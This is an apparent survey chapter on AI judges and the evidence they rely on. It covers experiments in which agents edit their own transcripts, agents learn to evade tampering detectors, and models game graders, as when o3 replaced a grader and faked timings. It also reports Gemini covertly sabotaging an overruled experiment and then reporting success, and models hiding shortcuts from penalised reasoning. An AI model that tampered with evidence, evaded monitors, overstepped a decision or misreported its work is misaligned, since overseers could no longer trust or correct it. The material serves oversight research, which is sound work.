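Some ways of improving the judge worked much better than others. A judge that checked the agent's story against the screenshots was much harder to fool, but one that accurately predicted hurried human verdicts passed the humans' mistakes on to the agent. A judge's accuracy on honest records poorly predicted how it would handle dishonest ones, so anyone choosing a judge to resist manipulation has to test it on manipulated records. Even a judge that the agent has never influenced can choose only among the answers the agent gives it.

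## Experiments that keep the judge and change the evidence

Better judges helped in the experiments above because they could see the facts. Other researchers have kept the same judge and changed what it can see, by withholding evidence, altering it or letting the judge collect more.

### The same judge with and without the source

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and wrongly replied that they did not settle the question. Nothing in the reply's careful wording revealed the mistake, and a judge model that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

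Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) made comparisons of this kind in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using seven public datasets that covered tasks such as question answering, summarising and translation. Their "blind" judge saw an AI system's output, sometimes with the question. Their "informed" judge was the same model with the same prompt, but also saw the material the output had to be consistent with, such as the retrieved passages or a source article.

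They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold, to test whether a better model could make up for the missing material. The table gives the range of scores across the three. F1 here rises when a judge finds more real errors and falls when it makes more false complaints. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

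| Test | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in 300 answers (F1) | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| Checking 1,100 claims (balanced accuracy) | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |

On the first test, a mid-tier judge with the source document scored 0.336, while the most capable judge scored 0.217 without it. On the second, the lowest score with the document was 0.775 and the highest without it was 0.587. Adding the document raised every judge's score by at least 0.188, while switching judges without it changed the score by at most 0.022.

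On the first test, the choice of judge mattered more when the passages were included. The gap between the best and worst judge was 0.14 with them and 0.03 without. This fits the weaker form of the claim, in which a better judge helps only if the evidence contains something to find. The second test did not show this pattern, as the three judges stayed within about 0.02 of each other with or without the passages.

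Examining the output more closely did not make up for lacking the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak gave a blind judge a tool for finding contradictions within an answer. The share of marked errors the judge found fell from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers were mostly internally consistent and contradicted only the passages.

A judge can also have the source and fail to use it. Adding the source raised balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents only from 0.689 to 0.700, and it lowered the share of errors found in translations out of English by 7 to 11 percentage points.

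### Flagging a fault without detecting it

A blind judge can look better than it is. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handled every case correctly, then copied the agent's runs and introduced one fault into each copy. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

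A small language model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. But it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

Mohammadi then separated the effect of the evidence from that of the instructions. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on these faults than on the matching correct runs. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. The judge therefore needed both the steps and instructions to check them to distinguish every faulty run from the correct ones.

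Even the step-by-step judge often missed false statements in the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to otherwise correct replies. The judge caught one particular promise every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. These results come from one simulated support desk and two small models, so the rates may not carry over to other judges.

### Withheld evidence and forged evidence

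In the *Blind Spot* experiments, the researchers withheld evidence from the judges, and no agent forged any. The missing evidence often made the judges harsher. On answers with no errors, the uninformed judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text, compared with 25% to 57% for the informed ones. An agent would gain little by hiding the source from a judge that reacts this way, whereas a forger would supply evidence that makes bad work look good.

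One of the experiments did use false evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak replaced the true source with one from a different question. False complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when the judge had the true source. But they did not choose the replacement to support the answer, as a forger would.

A test of question-answering models came closer to forgery. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of questions correctly with the true background material, 45% with none, and 33% when the material stated a plausible wrong answer as fact. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, scored 32% with no material and 36% with the false material. False evidence can therefore be worse than no evidence, but it was worse for only one of the two models, and neither was acting as a judge.

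A judge without the source can also do harm when a system acts on its complaints. In one experiment, language models revised their own answers after reading a judge's report, and a program measured the share of the user's requirements that the answers met. With a blind judge, which saw only the answer and not the user's instructions, the share fell from 84% to 70%. It rose to 87% when the models were simply told to revise, and to 88% when they read an informed judge's report. In a further test, a judge that saw the request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much damage as the blind judge.

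The theory behind these experiments had weaker support than the main comparisons. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the standard they had set, 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the quantitative predictions failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when the predictions were written. Some of their other results depend on how a program matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors, but the scores in the table above do not.

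### When the agent can edit the record

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) studied what happens when an agent can alter the record of its own work. The demonstration used eight scripted agents on one coding task. Two were honest, and six misbehaved in ways ranging from claiming success after a failed test to leaking a planted password. Ghosh then compared readers with access to different evidence.

| What the reader saw | Misbehaving agents caught, out of six |
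|---|---|
| The agent's claim of success | 0 |
| Whether the tests passed | 2 |
| The agent's report, test logs and changed files | 2 |
| A transcript the agent could edit | 5 |
| A copy of the transcript out of the agent's reach | 6 |

Two of the agents leaked the password. The reader of the editable version caught the agent that left the transcript unchanged but missed the one that altered it after the leak. The same kind of reader caught both agents when it had the protected copy. By the evidence-swapping test, the leak was missed because the transcript had been altered.

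The demonstration is small and has a single author. The judges were simple keyword searches, and a language model might have noticed that something was missing from the altered transcript. Ghosh scripted the agents, so their behaviour shows that such tampering can work, but not how often a real model would try it.

Ghosh also ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 forty times in the same environment. It never touched the transcript, so the 95% upper bound on the tampering rate in this setting is 8.8%. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the model apparently never noticed that it could edit the file. It did not open the transcript even in the half of the runs where the prompt named it and said a reviewer would read it.

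A larger experiment in *Truthgate* tested judges on an intact record. Ghosh gave three Claude models coding tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The models cheated 55 times, each time by writing code to fit the faulty test. A language-model judge that read the full record caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. The judge and the rules each wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

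The judge didn't need the record, since it also caught all 55 cheats from the agents' final reports alone. Ghosh had asked the agents to report what they had done, and every one admitted the cheat. Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats before anyone asked. The judge also came from the same model family as the agents. The result shows that a language model can interpret an honest record better than a short list of rules can, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle an agent that lies.

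### Records the agent cannot write to

Sometimes only a protected record contains evidence of tampering. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed a test so that it would pass, ran it, and then restored the original. The final files showed no sign of this, but a log of every action, kept outside the agent's environment, recorded it.

A protected log can also be tamper-evident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes logs that accept new entries but do not allow changes to old ones. It also describes logs in which a mathematical fingerprint links each entry to the one before, so that altering an entry breaks the chain. It reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents. However, a complete log may contain personal data and the agent's intermediate reasoning, which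 makes the log a target.

In Ghosh's demonstration, an unsigned copy of the transcript exposed as much misconduct as the signed record, because the agents had no access to either. The signatures add protection against later changes. When Ghosh removed four entries from a signed record, signature verification failed.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separate a log's integrity (nobody has altered its entries) from its completeness (it contains every relevant event), because a signature cannot restore an event that nobody recorded. An agent that writes its own signed log can leave something out. Testing for completeness requires a second record from a source that the agent does not control.

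Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the mail server shows that the email went out. But the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. The mail server can also reveal messages the agent never logged, provided every external email has to pass through it.

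Protecting a record from alteration does not prevent tampering with the scene it captures. In the cleaning example, engineers could lock away the camera's memory card and sign every photograph. But if the robot had already put a picture of a clean room in front of the lens, they would have an authentic, unaltered photograph of that picture.

### Judges that collect their own evidence

A judge can look for missing evidence instead of relying on a fixed set of material. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that open files, run programs or search for documents before reaching a verdict. The survey found no consistent advantage for these systems on three standard benchmarks. However, the judge's task in those benchmarks is mostly to compare two finished answers, so they only partly test whether collecting evidence helps.

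*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It used recordings of agents attempting computer tasks, with five attempts per task. The paper's system recreated the state in which each agent had left the computer and ran its own checks there. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the system picked a successful one 30 times. A judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts did so 24 times. The best published version of that transcript judge, which used a different model, did so about 28 times.

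The system can also find failures that the official tests miss. One agent's fast program for a matrix calculation passed the benchmark's tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with numbers of very different sizes, that produced a wrong answer. Verifying one attempt took tens of minutes, though, while the transcript judge took only seconds per task.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence for detecting harm done by an agent. One judge read the agent's actions and final message. Another used the same model but could only inspect the environment the agent left behind. The table gives the share of real harms that each judge caught and the share caught by at least one.

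| Environment | Harms | From the transcript | From the environment | By either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| General computer use | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

The judges missed different cases depending on whether they saw the transcript or the environment. A transcript may record that the agent saved a payment card without showing that it replaced the user's card with a fake one, which is visible in the environment. But if the harm is that the agent obeyed a malicious instruction that changed nothing on the computer, only the transcript contains evidence of it.

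Using both judges also produces more false alarms. On 86 harmless computer-use runs, the transcript judge raised 6 and the environment judge 14, so the pair would raise between 14 and 20. On the computer-use tasks, a single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the judge that had no transcript, and it made fewer checks of the environment (7.4 per run, compared with 18.5). Having the transcript seems to have made it less thorough.

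A judge that never reads the agent's account also avoids the misleading narration that worked in *Gaming the Judge*. Setia and colleagues kept an agent's harmful actions the same but told it in the task that it had permission. The transcript judge then caught the harm in 1 of 6 runs, down from 4, while the environment judge caught it in all 6 either way. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

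### Why a judge that looks for itself can still be fooled

An inspection replaces one source of evidence with another, and the agent may have altered the new one too. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that sends a separate program to look for missing evidence on the computer where the agent worked. The program can find things that the agent's screenshots left out, but it inspects the computer as the agent left it, so if the agent has altered a file, the program reads the altered version.

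In two of the six tasks where Sun and colleagues' system chose wrongly, it approved a failed attempt because it had checked the work against something the agent had changed. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database. The verifier compared the agent's answer with the agent's own repaired copy of the database, so an error in the repair appeared in both and they matched.

Replacing the verifier's model with a stronger one did not correct that verdict. The stronger model fixed some other mistakes, including one in which the weaker verifier had accepted an agent's own ranking of documents as the correct answer. But neither model detected that the repaired database was the wrong standard. Comparing it with an independent copy of the correct data would have exposed a bad repair.

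Inspecting the environment can also come too late to reveal harm. In one of Setia and colleagues' cases, the agent deleted documents, and the judge that saw only the final environment could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. The judge that read only the transcript missed the harm too, but a judge with both kinds of evidence caught it. A list of the files that existed before the agent started would have let the environment-only judge detect the deletion.

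The same thing could happen in the cleaning example. An inspector who enters the room can look behind the picture and under the bed. But if the robot has thrown away a stained rug, the inspector sees a clean floor and has no reason to fail the room. To catch this, the inspector needs a record that the rug was there, kept where the robot could not change it.

Inspecting the environment can also expose the judge to manipulation. You et al. warn that judges with access to files and websites may encounter prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the model reading it. An agent could leave such text where the judge will look. Better reasoning might help the judge ignore the text, but it would not restore a missing file.

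Designers can protect some of the judge's standards. Sun and colleagues' system works out what the task requires before it sees the agent's work, so the agent cannot get it to accept an easier goal. It can also use a snapshot of the files taken before the run. The judge can then compare the altered environment with the requirements and the snapshot, but these cover only what the designers thought to specify or save.

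## Training experiments in which the agent can alter the sensors

Most of the agents that altered evidence in the experiments above followed a script. To find out whether training leads an agent to tamper, researchers have trained agents in small simulated worlds where the agent can disturb whatever produces or carries its feedback.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab, a 3D simulator that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2020, has no protected reward channel. It records each reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent that pushes a block changes the reward it learns from. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings. REALab is for studying cases in which designers can't keep a record out of the agent's reach, as they sometimes can with protected logs.

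Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used the simulator to test a remedy. In their main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. They replaced the reward with a judge's approval of a proposed action. Approval already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the score for its next action. Each step then goes as follows:

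1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It takes one of them and asks the judge about the other.
3. The judge's score passes through the blocks, where the action just taken may corrupt it.
4. The training program uses the score to adjust only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the judge gives working 1 point and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the blocks hold. An agent that asks about the same action it takes sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the action it asks about is independent of the action it takes, and it tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 5 points on average to either score, so the agent sees an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, and working keeps its 1-point lead.

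The general proof is short. Let δ(s, k) be the judge's approval of action k in state s, let c be the corruption, and let π(k | s) be the probability that the agent chooses k. The average adjustment to the policy is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)]

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. These directions average to zero over the agent's own choices, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since c doesn't depend on k, the term containing c also averages to zero.

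| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since it gained nothing from moving them. Most of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that maximizes only its next score will throw a block in its path but has no reason to seek one out.

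In these experiments the judge scored the actions correctly from sound evidence, and the agent then altered the score. Kumar and colleagues used the blocks to represent a user's feedback or preferences, so the experiments most closely resemble judge manipulation. Decoupled approval removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the user in ways that raise every score equally, such as putting the user in a good mood.

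The proof does not cover what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which make the judge approve more of those same actions. For example, a user hooked on games will approve more of being offered a game. Forged evidence is often selective in the same way. A picture of a clean room makes "report that the room is clean" look right without improving the score of every other action. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab does not fully satisfy the proof's assumption, but suspect that the method tolerates some violations.

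### A detector that the agent learned to evade

The tampering detector in the table is a neural network that Uesato and colleagues trained on labelled episodes. When they tested it on an ordinary agent that was not in its training data, it detected every episode with tampering. They then used it in training, subtracting a penalty for suspected tampering and ending the episode whenever the detector's estimated probability of tampering was above 50%.

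The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. A judge that can spot every forgery by today's agents may therefore miss forgeries by an agent trained against it, which makes the weaker form of the claim less reassuring. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, but warn that an agent that has learned to evade it may look as if it has stopped tampering.

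### Approving each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea of short-sighted training at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training reinforces each action according to the sum of any immediate reward and the judge's score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

An ordinary agent chooses its action a in state s to maximise r(s, a) plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximises only

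rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the judge's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the judge.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by persuading a human rater that the action will turn out well. MONA thus reduces the incentive to prepare false evidence for later but leaves the judge open to persuasion now, which is almost the reverse of what a better judge would achieve.

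One experiment uses Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first box too.

The observed reward, which trains the agent, is 1 point for every box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each step. The ideal reward, which the agent never sees, gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box. If the agent takes 6 steps to deliver one box honestly and 20 steps to deliver two using the trick, the observed rewards are 0.94 and 1.80. The ideal rewards, before subtracting anything for steps, are 1 and 0.

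The trick depends on flaws in both the evidence and the reward function. The obstructed view kept the episode from ending after the first box, and the reward function gives credit for a second box that nobody wanted. Correcting either flaw would stop the trick.

The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also started one experiment with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so after training with MONA. Without this test, a method could seem to work only because its agents never discovered how to block the camera.

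### Why the blocked camera no longer pays

When the agent pushes a box in front of the camera, the judge scores that push immediately, based on its expected consequences. The score is low because the push has no apparent use in getting one box into the hole. The extra point arrives many steps later and does not count towards the push. The judge doesn't have to identify the push as tampering or detect anything wrong with the footage, because footage from the blocked camera isn't used to score the push that blocked it.

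MONA protects only against tricks that need more than one step. If a single action both covered the lens and brought the reward, MONA would reinforce it. The judge also needs to understand the proposed action well enough to tell whether it helps.

In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them, so the agent supplied the evidence used to judge its own program. Ordinary training led it to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. A judge had scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. MONA used the same scores but did not reward the test-writing step for making the later program pass. The agent trained with MONA received less observed reward but wrote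 programs that did better on held-out tests.

The advantage disappears if the judge's score depends on what happens after the agent acts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan from its summary alone. They rigged the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The MONA agent did not use nationality when another model scored the summary itself, but it learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone when a fixed model made the decision and the score was based on the result.

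An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good plans that the judge doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. A judge with the same understanding as those experts would not have approved it. MONA can still improve on human performance, because judging a move is often easier than finding it. In theory, if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and patch reward hacking in those systems.

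### When approval comes from a learned judge

In the main Camera Dropbox tests, the approval came from an oracle, a policy that already solved the task as intended. Real designers would have to use people or a model of them. Heath (2026) tried replacing the oracle with a learned judge in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Heath first checked the data released by Farquhar and colleagues. Under ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with oracle approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. These figures confirm the results of the original training runs but do not come from an independent one.

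The learned judge consisted of two simple classifiers, which took the time step, the state of the grid and an action as input. One estimated the probability that the agent was doing the task as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it was hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, Heath trained the classifiers on 512 examples and adjusted their outputs to make better probability estimates.

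| Training | Blocked camera and exploited it | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an oracle, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned judge | 0% | 11.9% |

The second zero is much less impressive than the first. In about 88% of cases, the agent with the learned judge neither did the task nor exploited the camera. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have taught it to do the task or to cheat. Heath acknowledges that the learned judge may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour.

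The learned judge also had better evidence than a modelled human judge normally would, because it was given the true state of the grid. Learning to recognise hacking requires correctly labelled examples of it, which a person who saw only the blocked camera's footage could not supply. Even a strong result would therefore not have shown what happens when the judge learns from people who were deceived.

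### Reading the tampering from inside a model

Researchers can also try to detect tampering using information encoded in a model, rather than remove the incentive to tamper. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at the research organisation Redwood Research built four datasets for this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each contains a trusted set, where the situations are simple enough for people to be sure the measurements are correct, and an untrusted set, where the measurements may be false and nobody supplies the right answers for training.

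When every measurement looks good, a case is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. A detector has to tell the two apart even though their measurements are the same.

One dataset turns the vault and diamond into short computer programs. Each program creates a list, called a vault, that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the vault. The program takes three measurements, checking whether the shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest object is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

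In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, rewrites the shine check to always give the right number, and rewrites the description to always mention a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive. In a real positive that looks similar, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond in place.

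Roger and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter language model to predict the three measurements from such programs. They gave it 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives. Like the SmartVault's predictor, the model may have to represent a theft and its cover-up to predict the measurements. The detectors are meant to find that representation in the model's internal state.

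The most successful detector uses examples of failed tampering. If a robot covers only one of two cameras, the photographs disagree, so designers know something is wrong without visiting the room. Roger and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. They trained it to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed, then tested it on programs whose measurements were all positive. It distinguished real positives from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93.

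A "dirtiness" probe learned to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. It scored 0.91. Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the model to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, but left out the untrusted cases where all were positive. This was meant to make the model rely on the diamond rather than on signs of tampering. It scored 0.89, but a variant to which that reasoning should not apply scored 0.90, so the explanation is doubtful. A fourth method erased information from the model's internal state about whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on the trusted cases.

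Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the true answers to serve as a ceiling for the detectors. They give its score only in a chart. They say in their discussion of the results that the detectors do not come close to the ceiling, but in their summary they say that four of them do.

Results were weaker on the other datasets. One contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive an auditor. The probe for failed tampering did best there, but still much worse than a probe trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. On a dataset of programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method clearly beat the simplest ones. A wrong program can fail one test and pass another without any tampering, so a probe can learn little from disagreement between tests.

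### What the model knows and an outside judge doesn't

When these detectors work, they do so by using evidence missing from the measurements. A more accurate model of a person reading the three measurements would not be improved by the detectors. Asking the AI model directly might not help either. Roger and colleagues expect that in hard cases its answer would be what people would believe, as the human simulator's is.

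In this dataset, though, a good programmer could also find the theft by reading the program. The scores show that a probe can recover the answer from the model's internal state, but not that this state contains information an expert couldn't work out from the same program. The method would matter most when an agent's actions are too complicated for people to follow.

No agent in this benchmark was trying to avoid the detector. The REALab detector worked until an agent trained against it, and a probe might fail in the same way. Training could also remove the failed attempts that the best probe learns from, since an agent loses reward when its measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues suggest replacing those attempts with human-written examples of partial tampering.

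The related paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) looked for unusual processing inside a model without using examples of failed tampering. Its models were trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and by a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. A detector learned the model's typical internal state on Alice's easy questions, then flagged hard questions where the state was far from that pattern.

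In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that such detectors were partly recognising the names. They used 16 names for each kind of character and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples. This usually made detection harder. One of the best methods, which also used unlabelled test examples, averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well across all the models and tasks.

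On Mistral, that method still scored 0.93 on questions where the faulty rule gave the same answer as correct reasoning. A judge who saw only those answers would have found nothing wrong. But the score means that the detector responded to how the model reached its answer, so someone would still have to check whether a flagged answer was wrong. Johnston and colleagues think the approach may be useful when the stakes are low, but not yet when they are high.

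## What has been seen in frontier models

Researchers deliberately made tampering possible in those small worlds. Evaluators have also caught leading commercial models misrepresenting their results, often in tests meant to measure something else. In many of these cases, the judge is a scoring program, and the evidence is whatever that program reads.

### A false time and a replaced grader

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of programming tasks. One required a fast calculation on a graphics processor, which a program scored for correctness and speed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. The model also disabled part of the timing, so the calculation seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the grader with one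 that always gave full marks.

Replacing the grader is judge manipulation. An intact grader would have failed o3's trivial program, while the replacement would have passed anything.

The false time is a fault in the evidence, since the same scoring program would have given a lower score given the true time. But a sensible judge would have rejected a time close to zero, so replacing the scoring program with one would also have prevented the high score. METR found cases on these tasks by looking for suspiciously high scores. A forged time only slightly shorter than the true one might have escaped that check.

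METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more often on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

### Cheating that misreports nothing

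Evaluators also count as cheating many actions that corrupt neither the judge nor the evidence. Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the centre's old test logs for successes that came from cheating. In a 2025 account on the NIST website, they give four rates, all of them lower bounds:

- Models found published answers online in 0.3% of logs on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.
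- On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, models looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs.
- On the same benchmark, they switched off checks to pass the tests in 0.2%.
- On an internal benchmark, they crashed a server in 4.8% of logs instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

Of these cases, only switching off the checks clearly falsifies the evidence. A model that looks up an answer submits a correct one, and an untouched channel would report the same answer. Neither swap changes the verdict. The evidence is accurate but doesn't show how the model got the answer. The crashed server case is similar, although a stricter judge might have asked for more than proof that the server was down.

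The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. Common methods were searching the internet, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. A model that succeeded by any of these methods would have submitted the real string.

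Rates of this kind vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The 0.3% for Cybench is a share of all logs, so the comparable figure is the share of all runs that passed by cheating. That share was 15.4% (41.5% passed, but only 26.1% did so without cheating), about 50 times the Cybench figure. Differences in the models, the prompts and the thoroughness of the search could all have contributed to the gap.

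Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating.

### When the model's own account is the evidence

People who cannot check an agent's work often rely on its own account of what it did. In the *Truthgate* tests, agents admitted every cheat when asked, but the models AISI tested did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it controls how much it writes at each step.

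*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of concealment. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe itself, but the project lead overruled the objection. Gemini then secretly replaced an input file so that the intervention had no effect. The training run finished normally, and Gemini reported it as a success without mentioning the change.

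A sound judge would probably have accepted that summary, while an honest summary would have stopped the release, so the problem was in the evidence. The project lead remedied this by asking directly whether the run had used the approved file, and Gemini admitted what it had done.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in 1 of 20, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Twenty runs per model is a small sample, though, and a model that sabotaged one run in ten would still go 20 runs without sabotage about 12% of the time.

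*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports a case outside a purpose-built sabotage scenario. A Gemini 3 agent based on an official tutorial received an unexpected reply from one of its tools. In its reasoning, it recognised both a clear rule and a way to obey it, but it then broke the rule and hid this from the user. This left the user with false evidence, though anyone who could read the reasoning could have caught the violation.

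Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use certain software and then added code to erase the traces. This is the behaviour closest to altering a log, but the account is second-hand and therefore a weaker source.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement.

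A penalty on written reasoning makes the penalised text less likely. The model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and a penalty that depends only on the text treats both the same. The swap tests show that the problem was in the evidence. A sharper reader could not find an admission that the model left out, but the original reader would catch the shortcut if given the reasoning the model would have written without the penalty.

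It is less clear whether this counts as tampering. Arguably it does, because the causal definition of an incentive does not require intent. Once a penalty depends on the reasoning, the reasoning lies on a path from the model's actions to its reward, so the model has an incentive to control it. But the penalty only made one kind of sentence rarer, which did not require the model to interfere with a sensor, a log or a reader in any single run, or to aim any step at whoever would read the text.

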